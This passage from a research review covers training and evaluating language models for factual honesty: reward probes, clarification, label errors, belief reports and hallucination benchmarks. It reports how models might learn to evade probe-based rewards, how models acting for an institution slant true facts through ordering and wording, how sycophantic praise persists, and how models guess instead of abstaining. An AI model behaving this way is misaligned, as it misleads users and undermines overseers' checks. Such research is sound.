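3. The model decided whether to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and wrote a suitable response.
4. Further probes scored the retractions and corrections. The reward multiplied this score by ratings for clarity and relevance.

Computing these rewards cost about $3,800 for 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search. The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, mostly by using the probes while the model was answering. Inserting the retractions and corrections into the text reduced errors in the rest of each answer, which accounted for 35 of the 58 points. The repairs themselves accounted for 13, and only 10 came from the trained model making fewer errors on its own. The full result also required choosing the best of 32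 attempts at each repair.

The side effects were small on the measures Prasad and colleagues chose. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't improve by saying less. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, while most other scores barely changed. Repeated corrections inside an answer occasionally made the text break down. The probes also missed 44% of the false claims, and the model failed to properly handle 42% of those they caught. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so an independent check would be valuable.

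To make it harder for the model to learn to evade the reward probes, Prasad and colleagues ran them on a frozen copy of the original model, whose activations the training couldn't alter. The probes worked equally well on the trained model's activations, which suggests it hadn't learned to evade them in this short run.

Other evidence supports keeping the probe separate from the weights being trained. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a study in which a probe fitted before training stayed largely reliable even when its score served as a reward, provided that no gradient passed through it. A gradient lets training adjust the activations directly to satisfy the probe, whereas without one the model has to find outputs that score well. Another study found that reinforcement learning can rotate the direction a probe reads while leaving the information intact. A developer who keeps using an old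 probe should therefore test it again on the trained model, because its score may fall when the direction has moved even if the model still holds the information.

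## Questions that a true-or-false label does not fit

Most of the training methods described so far, like most probes, rely on questions that someone has labelled with one correct answer. This works for a question about the capital of Australia, but many questions have several answers or none. One search engine user asked, "Who is the richest club in the championship?" without specifying the championship, the season or what counts as rich. The label in the Natural Questions benchmark is Manchester City, although that club plays in England's Premier League, one division above the Championship. GPT-4o answered Leicester City, which did play in the Championship in 2023–24, and was marked wrong.

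Questions that a true-or-false label does not fit are common. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a language model to classify 3,824 questions from four benchmarks. The model labelled 16% of the TriviaQA questions and 53% of those in FRAMES, a harder set, as underspecified, meaning that they have no single interpretation without more context. These shares are rough, because the model matched expert labels only 77% of the time. Ordinary requests are often even less specific. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) examined 3,580 queries from five benchmarks and found that most were open-ended, such as a request to summarise recent work on mRNAs.

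### Missing information

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured what models do when a question lacks a detail needed to answer it. They removed the main person or thing from each of 142 factual questions, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five recent open models answered both versions of each question, and two raters scored the replies.

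| | Correct | Wrong | Asked for the detail or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete question | 59.9% | 38.5% | 1.7% |
| Detail removed | 31.8% | 34.5% | 33.7% |

When the models answered an incomplete question, they were right 48% of the time, partly because some of these questions still contained strong clues. A correctness-only reward would give a guess 0.48 on average and a request for the missing detail nothing. Even a three-way reward with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers would barely discourage guessing, since a guess would average −0.04.

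Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, so users had little warning of errors. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but models hedged so rarely that hedging barely helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56). The 75.3% figure somewhat overstates the problem because raters counted only phrases such as "I think" as hedges and grouped "likely" with plain statements.

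A model can also answer and state its assumption, for example "If you mean Geronimo, he was an Apache." A user who meant someone else would notice at once. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions did this or mentioned the missing context. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged it. A correctness reward would also discourage it, because a grader with Geronimo's tribe as the label would mark "If you mean Sitting Bull, he was a Lakota" wrong even though it is true.

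### Training a model to ask

According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), language models mainly learn to answer questions and get little guidance on when to seek clarification. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, supply that guidance through the reward. Their method, CIGAsk, lets the model put up to three questions to a simulated user before it answers. The reward has three parts:

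- a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the final answer matches the reference answer;
- 0.3 times the information gained from each reply by the user;
- a bonus of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question, and a penalty of 0.3 for answering it without asking or for asking about a clear one.

A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the reference answer with and without the user's reply. The information gain is the log probability with the reply minus the log probability without it, kept within set limits. If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is ln 3, or about 1.1, and the question receives a reward of 0.33. A vague question whose reply leaves the probability unchanged receives no reward.

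The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables.

| | Answer score | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Asks when it is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0.31 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt that allows questions | 0.48 | 33% | 41% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.58 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.80 | 87% | 26% |

The training taught the model to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, which prompting had failed to do, but the model still asks for clarification too often. About 16% of PACIFIC questions are ambiguous, so in 100 questions it would ask for clarification on roughly 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones. The simulated user, played by GPT-4o, also always has the exact meaning of the question and answers every request for clarification. Some of the gain in accuracy may disappear with people who don't know what detail is missing.

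### Facts that change

One question in PACIFIC asks for the amount of an operating loss carryforward, but the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. Each figure is correct for its year. In other questions, the dependence on date is harder to notice. Huang and colleagues give "When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs?" as an example of an unclear name. The answer depends on whether the user means the football or the baseball team, and it also changes whenever that team qualifies again.

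When the answer to a question changes over time, a correctness reward based on a 2018 label trains the model to give the 2018 answer and penalises newer correct ones. The model also learns to leave out the date, since including it earns no credit. An answer that states the period it refers to stays true after that period ends, so a better label would include both the answer and the period for which it holds.

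Retraining a model on updated labels may not change everything that depends on the old ones. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents and tested them with direct questions and in a game called Guess the Capital, where the model's factual answers determine which card it chooses. The models gave the false answer to at least 95.8% of the direct questions, but the false training shifted their choices in the game by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Training on truthful corrections restored the direct answers but not the decisions. The facts in this study were false rather than outdated, but a developer who checks an update only by asking the question again could miss the same gap between answers and decisions.

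### Disputed questions

Some questions have no settled answer, however carefully the user words them. For example, a label that marks a tax as fair or unfair reflects the labeller's opinion, and a correctness reward trains the model to state that opinion as fact. Rewarding user approval instead would push the model towards each user's existing opinion.

Sadi and colleagues also gave their models 100 opinion questions. Raters judged 67.8% of the answers balanced when the question was complete, and 27.0% when information had been removed from it. This result was exploratory, and an incomplete opinion question may not leave much to balance. Balance is also a poor target when the evidence is one-sided, because giving a baseless claim as much space as a well-supported one misleads the user. Attribution is easier to check, because a statement such as "most economists in this survey opposed the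 tax" is true or false even if "the tax is unfair" is not.

Historical facts can be in dispute as well. One question in FRAMES is who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. The labelled answer, Almroth Wright, assumes that Franz Liszt's father died of typhoid. Huang and colleagues' classifier flagged the cause of death as contested, but this needs checking, because the same classifier misdated the 1939 film *The Wizard of Oz* to 1935. If the cause is uncertain, the best answer is "Wright, if it was typhoid", but training a model only to match the label does not reward it for including the condition.

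### Partly correct answers

A strict grader gives an answer that is nearly right the same score as nonsense. Many benchmarks soften this by counting shared words. Precision is then the share of words in the answer that also appear in the label, recall is the share of the label's words that appear in the answer, and the score, F1, is their harmonic mean. CIGAsk uses this score as its reward for the final answer. With "Manchester City" as the label, and leaving out "the" as such graders usually do, the arithmetic gives:

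| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester City | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Leicester City | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Manchester City, if you mean the Premier League | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

An answer that names the wrong club gets a higher F1 score than one that names the right club and adds a careful qualification. Training on this score would teach a model to leave out its assumptions and caveats. A language model acting as judge can detect that the qualified answer contains the label, and Huang and colleagues used such a judge alongside F1. But the judge also compares each answer with the label, so any mistake in the label carries over into its judgement.

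A developer can reward a model for answering numerical questions with a range. A standard score for 90% ranges sets the penalty at the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. For example, the heating value of coal coke, a question from AA-Omniscience, is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A range of 24 to 26 gets a penalty of 2, 20 to 30 gets 10, and 24.9 to 25.1 gets 2.2 because it narrowly misses the true value. A model gets the lowest average penalty by leaving a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above, so giving a narrower range than its knowledge supports does not improve its average score.

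Longer answers need a rubric, which lists the points a good answer should contain and gives credit for each. A rubric can reward stating an assumption or describing a dispute fairly, which a single label cannot. But rubrics take a lot of work to write, and Li and colleagues object that writing one for every training question does not scale. Rubrics also tend to favour longer answers, as HealthBench's do.

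When a question has several readings, a model can also list several answers. The multi-answer version of RLCR does this and gets better results on medical diagnoses than on HotpotQA.

### Wrong labels

A TriviaQA question asks who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" (or as "Here Comes The Bride"). These are two different pieces, the first by Mendelssohn and the second by Wagner. Only Mendelssohn is labeled correct, so Gemini 2.5 Flash got no credit for answering Wagner. A HotpotQA question asks for the code name of a landing barge that provided hot meals, but the labeled answer is Operation Neptune, the name of a military operation.

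Huang and colleagues tested how much question wording matters by having one model rewrite underspecified questions and another answer them. Scores rose by 8 to 20 points in seven of eight comparisons, and the researchers conclude that many apparent failures come from unclear questions. This conclusion is reasonable when a question lacks details, but the rewriting model could see the labels, so the researchers treat the gains as an upper bound. If a label is wrong, rewriting the question to fit it raises the answering model's score without making the benchmark more accurate.

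Raters can also agree and still be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, both raters marked requests for clarification as errors, although the scoring rules counted them as abstentions. They agreed on correctness 92.5% of the time, so the usual check did not reveal the mistake. A later audit changed 238 labels on incomplete questions to abstentions, which make up all the abstentions in the table above except one empty reply. Without the audit, the error rate on those questions would have been as high as 68% instead of 52%. In training, the same mistake would have penalised the models for their best responses.

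Calibration rewards have the same problem, because they measure agreement with the label. If 10% of the labels are wrong and there is no way to tell which, a model that is always right gets the most reward by stating 90% confidence.

### What someone believes

If a user says "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia" and asks which city they believe is the capital, the correct answer is Sydney. A psychiatrist's assistant or a note-taking tool needs to report such beliefs accurately, whether or not they are true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) studied whether models can distinguish belief, knowledge and fact. The journal version, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2025), tested 24 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, on 13,000 questions.

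Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises the results separately for models released before GPT-4o in May 2024 and for GPT-4o and later ones:

| | Older models | GPT-4o and later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Less likely to acknowledge the user's belief if it is false | by 38.6% | by 34.3% |
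| Loss of accuracy on a third person's beliefs | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models were much better at checking facts but hardly better at acknowledging a user's mistaken belief, which they tended to correct instead. They had little trouble with sentences like "Mary believes that...", so they could evidently distinguish what someone believes from what is true, at least when that person wasn't the user.

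*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) tested ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. The prompts had the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", with 18 verbs. With "believe", the models were 28 points less accurate on false claims than on true ones, and with "vaguely remember" they were 50 points less accurate. With "seriously doubt", they were 14 points more accurate on false claims.

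In about 43% of the reasoning examined, the model checked whether the claim X was true, although the question did not ask this. When X was false, reasoning that included this check led to the correct answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for reasoning without it. Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, averaged over four verbs such as "believe" and "think", and telling them to check facts lowered it to 37%. The models were therefore able to answer the question, but often judged whether X was true instead.

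Rewarding correct facts may well strengthen this habit, although neither study compared models before and after such training. Training on the benchmark itself would not fix it, because the right answer to Nguyen and Salim's questions is always "yes". A model could get a perfect score by agreeing with everything, which developers are trying to stop models doing elsewhere. The user needs one judgement about what they believe and another about whether it is true, as in "Yes, you said so, but the capital is Canberra", and a reward can score the two separately.

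### True claims that make a false account

A Llama 2 model wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that describes him as a swimmer who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports every claim, but the birth year is a swimmer's and the year of death is that of an American football figure with the same name. Chiang and Lee (2024) point out in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* that FActScore, which checks claims one at a time, gives this biography 100%. Their alternative, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person and checks each group against a single person's Wikipedia page. Human annotators applied both measures to biographies of people who share a name.

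| | Claims checked one at a time | Claims checked by person |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-2-13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on the first measure, claim-level precision, but lower on the second, so a developer who chose between them by the first measure would have picked the one whose answers mislead more. ChatGPT did best because it usually wrote a separate biography for each person, which is the right way to give several answers to an ambiguous request.

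The order of events can mislead too. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) rearranged the events in 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. In one example, Mike's violence leads Amy to break up with him and go out with John. In the rearranged version, the outing comes first and seems to provoke the violence. FActScore separated true summaries from rearranged ones no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.50), and the best existing checker, GPT-4o mini reading the whole text, reached only 0.64. Strictly speaking, the sequence in the rearranged summaries is false, but this falsehood is lost when a checker splits the text into claims. Zheng and colleagues' measure also checks the order of events and improved on existing claim-level methods by more than 8%.

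Newer models can mislead by changing the order and wording of true facts. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations, including GPT-5.4, three true facts in favour of a decision, such as buying a financial product, and three against it. The models summarised the facts once as neutral advisers and once for an institution with a goal, such as gaining customers. They mentioned 98.5% of the unfavourable facts when working for the institution, compared with 99.6% as neutral advisers. But they placed favourable facts ahead of unfavourable ones in about 11% more of the possible pairs, and all 12 configurations used wording that better suited the institution's goal. For example, a cost of up to $8,900 might become "just $8,900". A small language model judged the wording, so the size of that shift is uncertain, but measuring the change in order doesn't require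 a subjective judgement.

A reward for precision and detail would give both summaries nearly full marks. Training data can have the same flaw. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) examined 20 synthetic biographies that contained errors although they were assembled from verified claims. In 5 of them, the errors appeared when a model merged the claims into prose. Tian and Rizoiu studied models trained on misleading posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Even when the posts gave the correct count of 24, the models still generated claims that police had arrested people for arson, because the misleading part was the word "arrested", not the number.

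*RCMN* (2026) found that most misleading messages in influential public discourse work through omission, exaggeration, lost context and similar means rather than outright invention. Automatic checkers are not yet good enough to use as a training reward for avoiding such messages. In tests on news previews, *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that standard models missed many misleading omissions, while reasoning models caught more but also flagged harmless previews.

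## What released models have achieved

Most public comparisons of released models still use questions with one agreed answer, so they barely measure whether models mislead by omission or how well they handle disputed topics. On questions with an agreed answer, the best models of late 2026 clearly outperform those of a year earlier, and some now decline most of the questions they can't answer. It is much less clear how much of this improvement comes from training for honesty, because developers changed many other things at the same time.

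### Short factual questions

At the start of November 2026, a different model led each of the three measures that Artificial Analysis reports for version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46). Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Carbon with 11%.

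These figures are enough to work out roughly what Carbon and Fable did with every 100 questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.5 | 4.5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |

The most accurate model therefore gives a wrong answer, rather than no answer, to about seven in ten of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Compared with Carbon, it gives 9.5 more correct answers and 17.5 more wrong ones, so if a correct answer earns one point, it is the better choice only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.54 points.

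Argon's 4% hallucination rate also comes with limited accuracy. Its net score is at most 46, since it isn't among the top three, so it answers at most about 48% of the questions correctly. Even a model that knows very little can have a low rate. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate on the original questions, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, whose name suggests a very small model with about a billion parameters.

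When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found only three models with a net score above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, although its hallucination rate was 88%. Those scores are from the original questions. The leading score is now much higher, and the change of questions in version 1.1 can't explain the rise, because most models score lower on that version.

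### Long conversations

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on longer exchanges about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The researchers wrote 950 opening questions. Another language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each exchange. Outside programming, the tested model had to cite a source for its factual claims. An automated judge retrieved the sources, in full where possible, and counted a claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. For programming, the judge failed the whole response if it contained any invented package or function.

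Without web search, the average hallucination rate was 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. Search lowered these rates to 30.2% and 38.2%, respectively. Both models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better. The rates also include true claims attributed to the wrong source, so they overstate the share of false claims.

Search solved one part of the problem much better than the other, as the results for questions about research papers show:

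| | Faulty reference, without → with search | Claim not supported by the source, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |

A model with search usually cites a real paper but may still invent what the paper found. One answer correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but claimed that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, although its questions must have answers that don't change over time. Fan and colleagues point out that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they retrieved, which makes details hard to check. Claude also cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT more often cited research papers, which probably explains part of the gap between them. The judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of these decisions, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%.

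When models had to cite sources, errors became more common in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in the first reply reappeared later, which suggests that models build on their own mistakes. In programming, the error rate fell from turn to turn, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

A separate test used 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. Models tended to decline questions about the invented items and guess at those about the obscure ones, which fits the evidence that slight familiarity can suppress a refusal. The results also qualify the earlier finding that reasoning training weakens abstention. GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning switched on, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less.

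### Fifty published findings, tested again

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited didn't exist. In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these models rarely invent references.

Queen and Zou retested this finding and 49 other widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend over release dates and compared the trend's estimate of the effect on 30 September 2026 with the original effect. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

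| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Inventing references, abandoning a correct answer when challenged, miscounting letters |
| Weakened | 17 | Hallucinations in niche subjects, invented names of software packages, the reversal curse |
| Persists | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | Praise that follows the user's preference |

A problem can remain after a finding has "expired". If the measure is the share of invented references, the finding expires once the trend falls to 11%, but individual models can still be well above that.

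The table's two findings on sycophancy are that newer models are less likely to give up a correct answer under pressure but more likely to praise what the user already likes. One possible reason is that developers can reward a model for keeping a correct answer but have no answer key for how much praise a poem deserves. The retest didn't examine causes, however. It also doesn't show that models have become more sycophantic in general, since six of its eleven findings on sycophancy and deception expired.

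Queen and Zou published their analysis as a blog post without peer review, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises *Nature*'s coverage. The biologist Stephen Turner sees an advantage in this, arguing in a 2026 commentary, also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, that the results might have become outdated during months of review. He also criticises an April 2026 journal article for drawing general conclusions from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The choice of findings is a bigger concern than the format, because developers are most likely to notice and train against widely cited weaknesses, which may therefore fade faster than little-known ones.

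Invented references have meanwhile become more common in published science. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audits 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that 146,932 citations were hallucinated in 2025 alone. An audit in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues found only 4,046 in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The totals differ partly because Yin's audit also covers papers that no journal has reviewed, and the gap is so large that neither is a safe estimate of the scale. But Topaz and colleagues measured a steep rise, from about 4 invented references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026.

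The rise is compatible with the retest. Papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so those from early 2026 can't reflect models released later that year. More researchers now write with language models, and some use older ones. The effects of a weakness can therefore persist long after the newest models have stopped showing it.

### Developers' own figures

In August 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 68% fewer responses with a factual error in the company's own tests. The Decoder noted at the time that nobody outside OpenAI had verified the claim. The figure is also relative, so it doesn't show how many errors remain. A 68% reduction could mean a fall from 50 faulty responses in 100 to 16, or from 10 to about 3.

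According to OpenAI's system card for these models, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a language model with web access looked for the errors. OpenAI chose prompts that were likely to cause hallucinations, and it warns that the rates don't represent ordinary use. The set of user-flagged conversations favours any new model, because it contains the old models' failures but not those peculiar to the new one. This bias can't explain the whole result, since Sol improved about as much on the other two sets.

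The card describes the training data and how OpenAI filters it, but doesn't describe a method for reducing factual errors. In its announcement, OpenAI attributes the improvement to Sol's better use of the sources it finds, which is partly a gain in searching and reading. Such gains can also be lost, as they were when the October update made GPT-6 Luna less accurate.

### Separating the causes

HalluHard allows comparisons between models that differ in fewer ways than successive releases usually do. The table starts with OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model and ends with GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search, with one change at each step.

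| Change | Average hallucination rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-5 nano to the full-size GPT-5 | 85.1% → 71.8% | 13.3 points |
| Reasoning switched on | 71.8% → 64.8% | 7.0 points |
| From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 64.8% → 53.8% | 11.0 points |
| Web search switched on | 53.8% → 38.2% | 15.6 points |

Search made the largest difference here, and an even larger one for Claude Opus 4.5 (29.8 points). New honesty training could account for some of the third step, but so could better data or more knowledge. The first two steps don't isolate a single change either, since OpenAI may have trained the small model or the reasoning mode differently. The reductions also don't all carry over to other developers' models. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one (76.8% and 75.8%).

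Search can also hide large differences in what models know. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on the part of a Google test without search. On the part that allowed search, they scored 83.8% and 73.2%. A user who sees only the scores with search might think Claude learned facts in training that it found on the web.

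AA-Omniscience avoids this problem because it doesn't allow search, and its scores for two Google models allow a useful comparison. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed an accuracy of 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The successor's net score of 33 implies that it answered about 22 questions in 100 wrongly, a hallucination rate of about 49%, compared with the 88% first reported for Gemini 3 Pro. More knowledge can't explain that drop, because accuracy hardly changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have withheld many wrong answers while still giving almost as many correct ones, which is what training for abstention is meant to do. The scores don't show whether Google used such training or the model simply became better at judging its own answers.

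xAI's models offer a closer link to a method the developer has described. Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64% in November 2025. By April 2026, Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed, 17%. The penalty for undesirable behaviour that xAI used in training Grok 4.20 may have helped, but the two models differ in too many other ways to credit it with the improvement, and a penalty for deception need not discourage sincere guesses.

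Outsiders could settle such questions if developers released a copy of each model after every stage of training, as Tülu 3's developers did. The comparisons above of leading commercial models cover only finished products, so they cannot separate the effects of size, data, reasoning and honesty training.
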